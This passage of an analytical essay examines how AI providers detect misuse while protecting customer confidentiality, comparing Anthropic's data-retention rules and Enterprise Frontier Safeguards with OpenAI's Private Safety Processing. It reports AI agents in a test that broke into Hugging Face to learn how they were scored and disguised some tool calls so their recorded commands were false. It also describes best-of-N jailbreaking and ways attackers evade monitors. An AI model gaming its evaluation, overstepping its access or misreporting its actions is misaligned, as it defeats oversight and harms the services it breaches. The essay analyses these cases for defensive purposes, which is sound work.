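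Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse makes the same division explicit. The company uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts connected to reseller networks, and separate classifiers to detect attempts to extract the model's abilities. The largest campaign it describes involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

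That is roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds. A busy coding agent could produce as many, so an activity limit low enough to expose the campaign might also have interrupted legitimate developers. A monitor that can compare accounts has a better chance, because thousands of developers would rarely share payment details or start and stop together.

Resellers can also obscure the metadata. According to The News, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic quickly moved to another. Some accounts in that campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so sharing a network did not prove that accounts had the same owner.

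### Cases in which content looked harmless

Sometimes the metadata was more suspicious than the text. In April 2026, Anthropic found a company that used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic concluded that no single exchange revealed the deception. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

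A similar case involved poxvirus research. A customer of a reseller used Claude to draft a grant application, and Anthropic's biological safety classifiers did not block it because the work could serve either medicine or weapons. The account had a randomly generated email address, was created shortly before the work began, and shared connections with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic concludes that in such fields it needs information about the account and the institution to judge whether a user is legitimate.

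In both cases, the metadata showed that someone was evading Anthropic's rules on who may use Claude, but not that the dating profiles were fake or that the research concerned poxviruses. Many customers of the same resellers may simply have wanted cheap access to Claude, or access they couldn't otherwise get, and their accounts would have looked equally suspicious.

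## The case for giving a monitor content and history

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a monitor has to compare a user's requests over time to catch the most serious misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic turned this argument into a rule that business customers had to let their prompts and outputs stay in storage. The case for the rule has four steps:

1. Some serious misuse is visible only across many interactions.
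2. Metadata often cannot separate that misuse from legitimate work.
3. A monitor therefore needs stored content.
4. The model provider should therefore hold that content.

Customers mostly objected to the provider holding their data, and within three months Anthropic had agreed to drop that requirement for eligible businesses.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. It required that all prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. This changed nothing for consumer subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it affected organisations with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis by the research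 firm Forrester, using either model overrode such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some of the models' capabilities serve harmful purposes as well as harmless ones, and that some attacks appear only when a system examines many requests together. It also limits human review. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Forrester adds that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data and to use it only for safety.

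Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged content can stay for up to two years, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*. False flags could also extend retention for customers who have done nothing wrong. If a company ran 100,000 harmless sessions a month and the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, data from 100 sessions a month could be kept for longer than 30 days.

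In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic acknowledged that its data retention rule posed a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. A company that accepts a commercial risk for a policy probably believes in it, though its argument could still be wrong.

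### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic's simplest example is an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. A single variation may look like an odd question, but 300 in an hour are easy to recognize as an attack.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters a subtler example. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

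A small calculation shows why history helps. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds double with each one:

odds after n requests = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 2ⁿ

| Requests linked to one user | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
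| 1 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests never gets beyond the first row. History makes a pattern visible, but it doesn't show whether the pattern is innocent. Real requests are not independent of one another. A security tester hired to probe a company's systems may send all 20 in an ordinary day, so a monitor that simply multiplied the odds would flag the tester with 99% confidence.

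The examples show that such misuse exists, but not what share of serious misuse it makes up or why a monitor should keep 30 days of history rather than three or 90. An hour might be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used their stolen key for about three weeks, which fits within 30 days, but the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba lasted longer, from May to July. A monitor may still recognise a campaign from part of it, so the history doesn't have to cover the whole attack.

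### What metadata leaves undecided

*ANT*'s classifiers missed some malicious runs, and Zavrak got weak results from metadata. Both findings support the claim that metadata often cannot separate misuse from legitimate work. Metadata can be more useful for finding out who is behind an account, since payment details and coordinated timing helped Anthropic link thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Motive is harder still to infer from a traffic log. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They might have wanted to steal the answers to their test or to find out how it was scored, and either aim could have led them to the same servers. A report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want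 to understand the scoring.

The investigators based this on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They therefore judged the agents' motives from plenty of content and very little timing data, whereas a metadata-only service receives almost the opposite.

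Content has weaknesses as evidence too. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some tool calls by running a different command from the one recorded. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious cases, but they acknowledge that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in a transcript. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Even when complete, a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

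There was also far too much text for people to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. A safety service receiving full content from thousands of companies would have the same problem on a larger scale and would have to rely on automated readers for nearly everything.

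Investigators need to know an agent's motive to decide what to fix, but a monitor may be able to stop the agent without knowing it. If an agent with no reason to contact an outside company's servers starts doing so, a list of permitted destinations is enough to block the connection. The METR case is therefore a stronger argument for giving content to investigators than for giving it to every monitor in real time.

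### Whether the monitor has to store the content

A monitor could read each request as it arrives, record a score and discard the text. The calculation above needs only a running total for each user. Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding the data immediately is not enough, because the monitor then has nothing to compare across sessions and accounts. This is a good objection to keeping nothing, but it has less force against keeping scores or short summaries, which a monitor can also compare.

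Stored text is more useful than a stored score when investigators don't yet know what to look for, because a score reflects only what the monitor was checking for at the time. If researchers discover a new kind of jailbreak on June 20, they can search stored prompts for earlier uses of it, but a score from June 5 won't help them unless it happened to measure the right thing. Forrester lists dealing with new jailbreaks and novel attacks among Anthropic's purposes for the data, along with reducing false alarms. To learn why a classifier flagged a harmless request, someone generally has to reread the request.

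METR's investigation shows how much an early selection of transcripts can miss. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In mid-August it added an overlapping set of 1,196 from a broader search, and the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report. The broader set covered July 7 to 13, so under a 30-day retention limit, any transcript that nobody had flagged would have expired by then. However, these were records of OpenAI's own test, so keeping them longer exposed no customer's secrets.

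The same policy has much greater drawbacks when the work is confidential. If the agent in the contract review resends the whole conversation each time, as Codex does, three of its four requests contain the draft contract and two contain the standard terms. A store of complete requests would hold all five copies, along with the summary for the lawyer's colleague.

Anthropic has not always required content to be stored. While it prepared a replacement for the 30-day rule, it offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable, with its real-time classifiers still running. It may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to misuse the model, or it may have feared losing them as customers. The first reason only partly justifies the exception, because Anthropic also cites the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as a reason for monitoring, and someone who steals a reputable company's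 key could still misuse the model.

### Who should hold the content

Even if a monitor needs stored content, the provider doesn't have to hold it. METR's investigators, for example, examined the transcripts on OpenAI's premises. Different organisations can store the data, run the detection software and review the alerts.

Anthropic's own rule already let other companies hold the required copy of customers' content in some cases. According to the July edition of Anthropic's retention page, content that customers sent through Amazon's Bedrock service stayed with Amazon, and content sent through Google's agent platform stayed with Google.

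The argument that the provider should hold the content requires another premise. The best candidate is that some customers are attackers, who can delete or alter any logs they control. No provider should rely on records kept by an account opened last week under a false name. This is a good reason to hold unknown customers' content, but a poor reason to hold the content of a bank that has its own security staff and regulators.

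The argument may also assume that a monitor has to compare customers with one another, since a single company would see only its own part of a campaign spread over 24,000 accounts. But the provider already has the payment and sign-in records that link such accounts. Detection software could read the text from separate stores if each customer gave it access, though this would be slower and would depend on every customer keeping the access open. The provider's expertise in recognising attacks is a reason for it to run the software, but it can do that without owning the storage.

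Customers had practical reasons to resist. Anthropic developed its replacement with more than 100 of them, and reports two main concerns about the data:

- **Another data holder.** A company that adds a trusted data vendor has to notify its own customers and update its contracts.
- **Outside readers.** Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These customers wanted their own trained staff to review any alerts.

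Companies could also be affected by Fable without choosing it. Forrester warns that any software supplier could switch to Fable overnight, before its customers had assessed it. A law firm that avoided Fable might then find its document-management supplier sending client files to the model.

Forrester also worried about government access, noting that the 30 days matched a period in a White House framework for AI companies to share new models with the government. That framework covers access to models before release, not customers' prompts, so the match is weak evidence of a connection. The broader worry is more reasonable, because a court can order a company to hand over a copy it still has.

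Microsoft's reaction received the most attention. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* says that Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on June 10 that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the retention requirement. Windows Report described the restriction as temporary and said Microsoft feared employees might accidentally share confidential information.

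OpenAI put more pressure on Anthropic in August by announcing Private Safety Processing, which it said could detect misuse across related interactions while preserving ZDR. Anthropic announced its own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with the release of Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. Under the new system, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic or a cloud partner runs the detection. Anthropic still argues that monitoring needs content and history, but no longer claims that the provider must hold them.

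The title of Willing's article is slightly exaggerated, because the 30-day rule is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that the rule applies to: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The table shows the situation in late November 2026.

| Customer | What happens to prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| Most users of the six models | They stay in storage for at least 30 days, followed by automatic deletion with the exceptions for flagged and legally required data |
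| Eligible organisations using Fable for internal business applications | Anthropic offers ZDR for a limited time |
| Organisations in the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | They go into cloud storage that the customer controls |
| Users of Anthropic's other models | The customer's existing agreement and settings apply |

Pogorelec reported the public beta on November 25. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June policy continues for non-enterprise subscribers. It is debatable whether these subscribers are less entitled to confidentiality, since a solo lawyer has the same duties to clients as a large firm does.

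Moving the data also doesn't answer the objection to keeping a copy at all. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, distinguishes between where a mandatory copy is kept and whether it has to exist. If the original retention period carries over, a company that deletes drafts every night to limit what a thief or an opposing lawyer could obtain would still have to keep them for 30 days.

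### What EU law requires

European law gives companies reasons to record both less and more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information relating to a person who is directly or indirectly identifiable. It mentions online identifiers and location data as possible identifiers, so metadata is not generally exempt.

A Claude Code record that includes the user's email address is clearly personal data. If the company filters out the address, whether the record is still personal data depends on who holds it. It is still personal data for the employer, who can match installation 91c4 to a laptop and its user. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymous data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A safety service has such means if it still holds an older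 session with the email address attached.

In 2022, the same court ruled that the GDPR's stricter rules for matters such as health and sexual orientation can cover information that reveals such facts only indirectly. Metadata showing an employee's repeated calls to a clinic's booking tool could therefore count as health data, even with every message removed. A company's secret plan to buy a rival is not personal data in itself, so its protection has to come from contracts, trade-secret law and professional duties of confidentiality.

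The GDPR also requires data minimisation. An organisation may process only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. This weighs against storing every prompt for 30 days in case one proves useful. But a record that can't serve its purpose isn't adequate, and the GDPR's preamble lists network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

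The evidence about detection also matters legally, because a company that wants to store content has to explain why storing less would not work. *ANT*'s results would help it justify storing content to detect malware writing. Storing content to link fraudulent accounts would be harder to justify, because metadata may be enough. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements is too broad. The regulation covers such data only where it relates to people, and it has no general ban on storing it.

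The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore count as high-risk, but one that reviews a company's own supply contract probably would not.

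These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment to the act postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect in August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

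Six months is much longer than Anthropic's 30 days, but the act requires logs of events, not a complete store of prompts and outputs. The logged events must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, and those contents include some input data. The supplier of a recruitment agent has to decide which events are enough, and may conclude that the logs need some content to explain a rejected application.

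The logging duty also gives little support for having the model provider hold the records. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on Claude and sells it to employers, the firm is normally the supplier of the high-risk system and the employer is its user. Both have to keep the logs they control, and Anthropic would not acquire that duty just because the tool uses its model.

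## Keeping content with the customer and sending out only alerts

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system in which software reads a business customer's prompts and outputs but the provider's employees do not. The customer can keep the stored copy. When the software finds signs of misuse, it sends a safety signal, a short alert that may contain only a category and a severity.

The software reads the full text, so this is not metadata-only monitoring. The customer's privacy depends on what the software can pass on and to whom.

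### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already screens the requests of customers with ZDR agreements, but it evaluates each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which appeared on August 19, previews an addition called Private Safety Processing that compares related interactions. If the lawyer's agent ran on an OpenAI model, a review would go roughly like this:

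1. The prompts and replies, including the text of both contracts, go into storage that the lawyer's company controls.
2. An automated system reads them together with related interactions and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. If it finds one, the company receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The company investigates in its own records. To appeal, or to explain legitimate work, it can choose to share content with OpenAI.

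OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's employees have no copy of the keys, but the automated system must be able to use them to read the text. The encryption therefore keeps content from employees only if they cannot get the decrypted text through the software. It also doesn't protect a live request, because an ordinary model server needs readable text to produce an answer.

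The announcement does not define "related" interactions. It mentions agents that continue after a user tells them to stop, which a monitor could detect within one session. It also mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts. To detect them, a monitor might have to compare content from several customers' stores.

The rule that employees see no content has one exception. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it appears in a footnote. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. A reviewer could therefore see a confidential medical photograph from a children's hospital if it were flagged by mistake.

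OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), a November article on the security of such systems, links to the white paper. By then, Private Safety Processing was half of a package called Private Intelligence, which OpenAI introduced on September 29, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The other half, Private Inference, is meant to isolate customers' data while the model runs. OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers in late November. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Private Inference as an alpha product with no published price but gives no launch stage for Private Safety Processing.

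### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026 as an alternative to its 30-day rule for eligible businesses. Anthropic describes three controls, and a customer has to switch on each one it wants:

- **Customer-owned storage** keeps the prompts and outputs in the customer's own cloud account, under its access rules and audit logs.
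- **Customer-managed encryption keys** let the customer control the keys to that data.
- **Fully automated review** means that no Anthropic employee has to look at the content.

Enabling only the storage control may not rule out human review. The version that launched in November may be stricter. Pogorelec reports that only automated monitoring systems can access conversations on the provider's side, and that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can review them.

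The automated system checks a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which the customer's security staff can fetch from their storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the staff have to look up the conversations themselves.

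The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can apply their own retention policies to it. Those policies could limit the monitoring, because the systems can't analyze activity from before the oldest stored record. If a company deleted everything each night, they would have at most a day of history, too little to connect the steps of a slow attack. A minimum storage period would solve this, but would give the customer less control.

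What Anthropic itself receives is less clear. The September announcement states that flags go directly to the customer and lists no signal for Anthropic. But Anthropic runs the detection on its own platform, so it could at least count the flags unless the design prevents this. For customers with temporary ZDR, Anthropic states that its enforcement systems still apply and that it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. To do so, it would have to know which account had misused the model.

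Anthropic may learn less about customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google. Pogorelec reports that in those cases the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment.

The public beta did not support Microsoft's platform at launch. Pogorelec's list of supported platforms also omits Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic had promised to support. However, a company can run Claude Code through some of the listed platforms. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

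| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of content | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a version under development | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses that option |
| Keys | The customer controls them, including for content that OpenAI stores | The customer can choose to control them |
| Reviewer | Automated systems, then the customer's staff; OpenAI's staff review only flagged images of possible child abuse | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google, then the customer's staff |
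| Signal | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | Safety Case to the customer; no stated signal to Anthropic |
| Appeal | The customer can share content with OpenAI | The announcement describes no procedure |

These descriptions come from the two companies, directly or through news reports. Anthropic's announcement also quotes many customers who approve of EFS, including Wells Fargo, which says Anthropic gave it "exactly what we asked for". But some of these customers helped design the system, and all of them commented before it launched. Their approval shows that the design suits them, but it doesn't show that the detection or the privacy controls work.

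### What a safety signal reveals

A single signal reveals very little. If a provider uses eight categories and four levels of severity, there are 32 possible signals, so the category and severity together convey at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. The 64 KB draft contract in the earlier example contains more than 500,000 bits.

But a provider that can suspend an account also knows which account each signal concerns, and normally when it arrived, so it can count an account's signals over time. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with 100 false flags a month, is a law firm. Chance alone would rarely push its monthly count above 120.

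Suppose one of the firm's clients suffers a ransomware attack. The firm's agents spend the next month reading technical reports on the malware, which triggers another 60 signals in the cyber category. The provider could see that the count had risen to 160 and roughly when the rise began. It might guess that the firm was handling a security incident, perhaps before the client had told its customers. Similarly, a run of biology signals from a drug company could reveal the start of a confidential research programme.

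The category is therefore sensitive even though it is small. Claude Code's telemetry omits a similar category by default, but in OpenAI's design it is half of what the provider receives.

How much a signal reveals about an individual depends on whether it identifies a user or only an organisation. Cognition, which sells coding agents, says in Anthropic's announcement that customer data and identities will never leave the company. If so, a signal would identify Cognition but not the client whose code the agent was writing. Identifying only the account holder doesn't protect a lawyer who works alone, because the lawyer is the account holder.

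Sending weekly totals would hide some of this detail, but a signal that arrived several days late could not help to stop a break-in.

A Safety Case can also leak information inside the customer's company. Even a brief description of an agent's repeated attempts to open an acquisition folder would reveal that the folder exists. The security analyst who handles the case may not be one of the few employees allowed to know about the deal.

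The five-bit limit also doesn't restrict what the categories mean. Software that reads every document could report "possible acquisition" in as few bits as "possible malware". Customers therefore need to know what the categories are and whether the provider can change them without notice.

### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both systems work best when the customer and the provider want the same thing. If a thief steals a bank's API key, the bank wants to stop the thief and has the sign-in records and stored conversations it needs to investigate. The same applies to an employee who misuses an agent, unless that employee also handles the alerts.

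An alert is much less useful if the organisation itself is the attacker, because it warns the attacker that the monitor has noticed something, and the attacker controls the stored evidence. For example, if the company that Anthropic caught impersonating people on dating apps had been using EFS, the Safety Case would have gone to the people running the deception.

OpenAI's design has an advantage here because OpenAI receives its own signal and can suspend an account without the customer's help. But it would have to decide with very little information. A severe cyber signal could come from an attack or an authorised security test, and OpenAI's staff cannot open the conversation to find out which. In an appeal, an attacker could submit a misleading selection of content, and an innocent law firm might be unable to share privileged documents that would clear it.

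Anthropic relies partly on limiting EFS to eligible organisations, so an account under a false name would probably stay under the 30-day rule. This addresses much of the misuse Anthropic has reported, which often came from fraudulent accounts and resellers. It is weaker against an established company that later misuses the model. Anthropic also lets the makers of some products built on Claude extend temporary ZDR to their business customers, and it may know less about those customers.

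Suppose a criminal uses keys stolen from five companies, and the activity on each key looks only mildly suspicious. No single company can see the whole attack, but a provider that received all five signals could notice that they had the same category and arrived close together. The same account and timing information that could expose a law firm's case would help the provider connect the attacks.

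Keeping content with the customer also gives the customer more work. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says that OpenAI wants the vendor to hold the alert while the customer holds the case. Gogia argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it. At ten minutes each, the law firm's 100 false alerts would take about 17 hours a month. A large bank could easily handle that, but a small firm might start to ignore the alerts.

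EFS also limits the provider. Anthropic cannot train its classifiers on the stored conversations, and its staff cannot read a flagged conversation to find out why the system made a mistake. It would have to rely on customers to report and explain false alarms.

### Checking the promise from outside

Gogia considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible and says the hard part is verification. A customer can already check some of what the provider's software does. If the content is in the customer's own cloud account, the audit log can show when the software read a file or used a key, and the customer can cut off access. But the log covers only activity in that account, so it doesn't show whether the software kept a copy or passed the text to an employee.

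Secure hardware could help to close this gap. In the systems Miller describes, the provider runs the model on a protected machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and only the code inside it can read the prompt. The check has several steps:

1. The provider publishes the source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. (This kind of fingerprint is a short code computed from the program, unrelated to traffic patterns.)
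2. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code actually running.
3. The customer's software checks the certificate before it sends an encrypted prompt.
4. Public logs preserve the certificates, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

The same method could apply to a safety reviewer. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, so the talk explains the company's approach but is not an independent test of it. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

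A safety monitor's detectors have to change as attackers find new methods, and each change gives auditors new code to check. A provider may also have good reason to keep its detectors secret, because publishing them could help attackers avoid them. It might publish only the code that controls what leaves the protected machine. Outsiders could then confirm that the signal contains just a category and a severity, but they still wouldn't know what triggers each category.

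OpenAI's August announcement does not mention secure hardware, but Faisal reports that Private Inference keeps prompts and responses encrypted while processing them in isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. The safety review reads the same text, so it would need similar protection to keep content from OpenAI throughout.

Miller describes how such protection can fail, using evidence from smaller providers. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attack also depended on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected machine.

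At another provider, NEAR AI, the approved software itself was flawed. An attacker combined two flaws to run malicious code between November 6 and 8. Outside reviewers had warned in August that some of the software's controls had no password, but they missed both flaws.

A third case involved Venice, which resells access to models and advertises end-to-end encryption. A researcher found that someone in control of Venice's servers could substitute their own encryption key and read the model's answers. Volunteers had done four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, without noticing the flaw.

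These cases show that an attestation identifies the code without proving that it is free of flaws, and that it does not protect data elsewhere in the system. They don't show that secure hardware makes providers less safe. Miller notes that the sample is small, and larger companies may have more staff to find such mistakes. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind these three services, and of no reward programme for people who report its flaws.

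None of the three cases involved OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety review. Miller's method would work on those systems only if the companies published enough code and attestation evidence for outsiders to examine.

Even a perfectly verified enclave would leave the customer's account, payments and request times visible. OpenPCC, an open standard for confidential AI computing, is designed to hide these too. Its introduction, on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, argues that prompts are safe from theft and subpoenas only if they are never stored, and that users must remain anonymous. Anonymity would protect the law firm in the example from a provider that counts its alerts. But a provider that could not link a user's requests also could not detect misuse spread across them or know which account to suspend.
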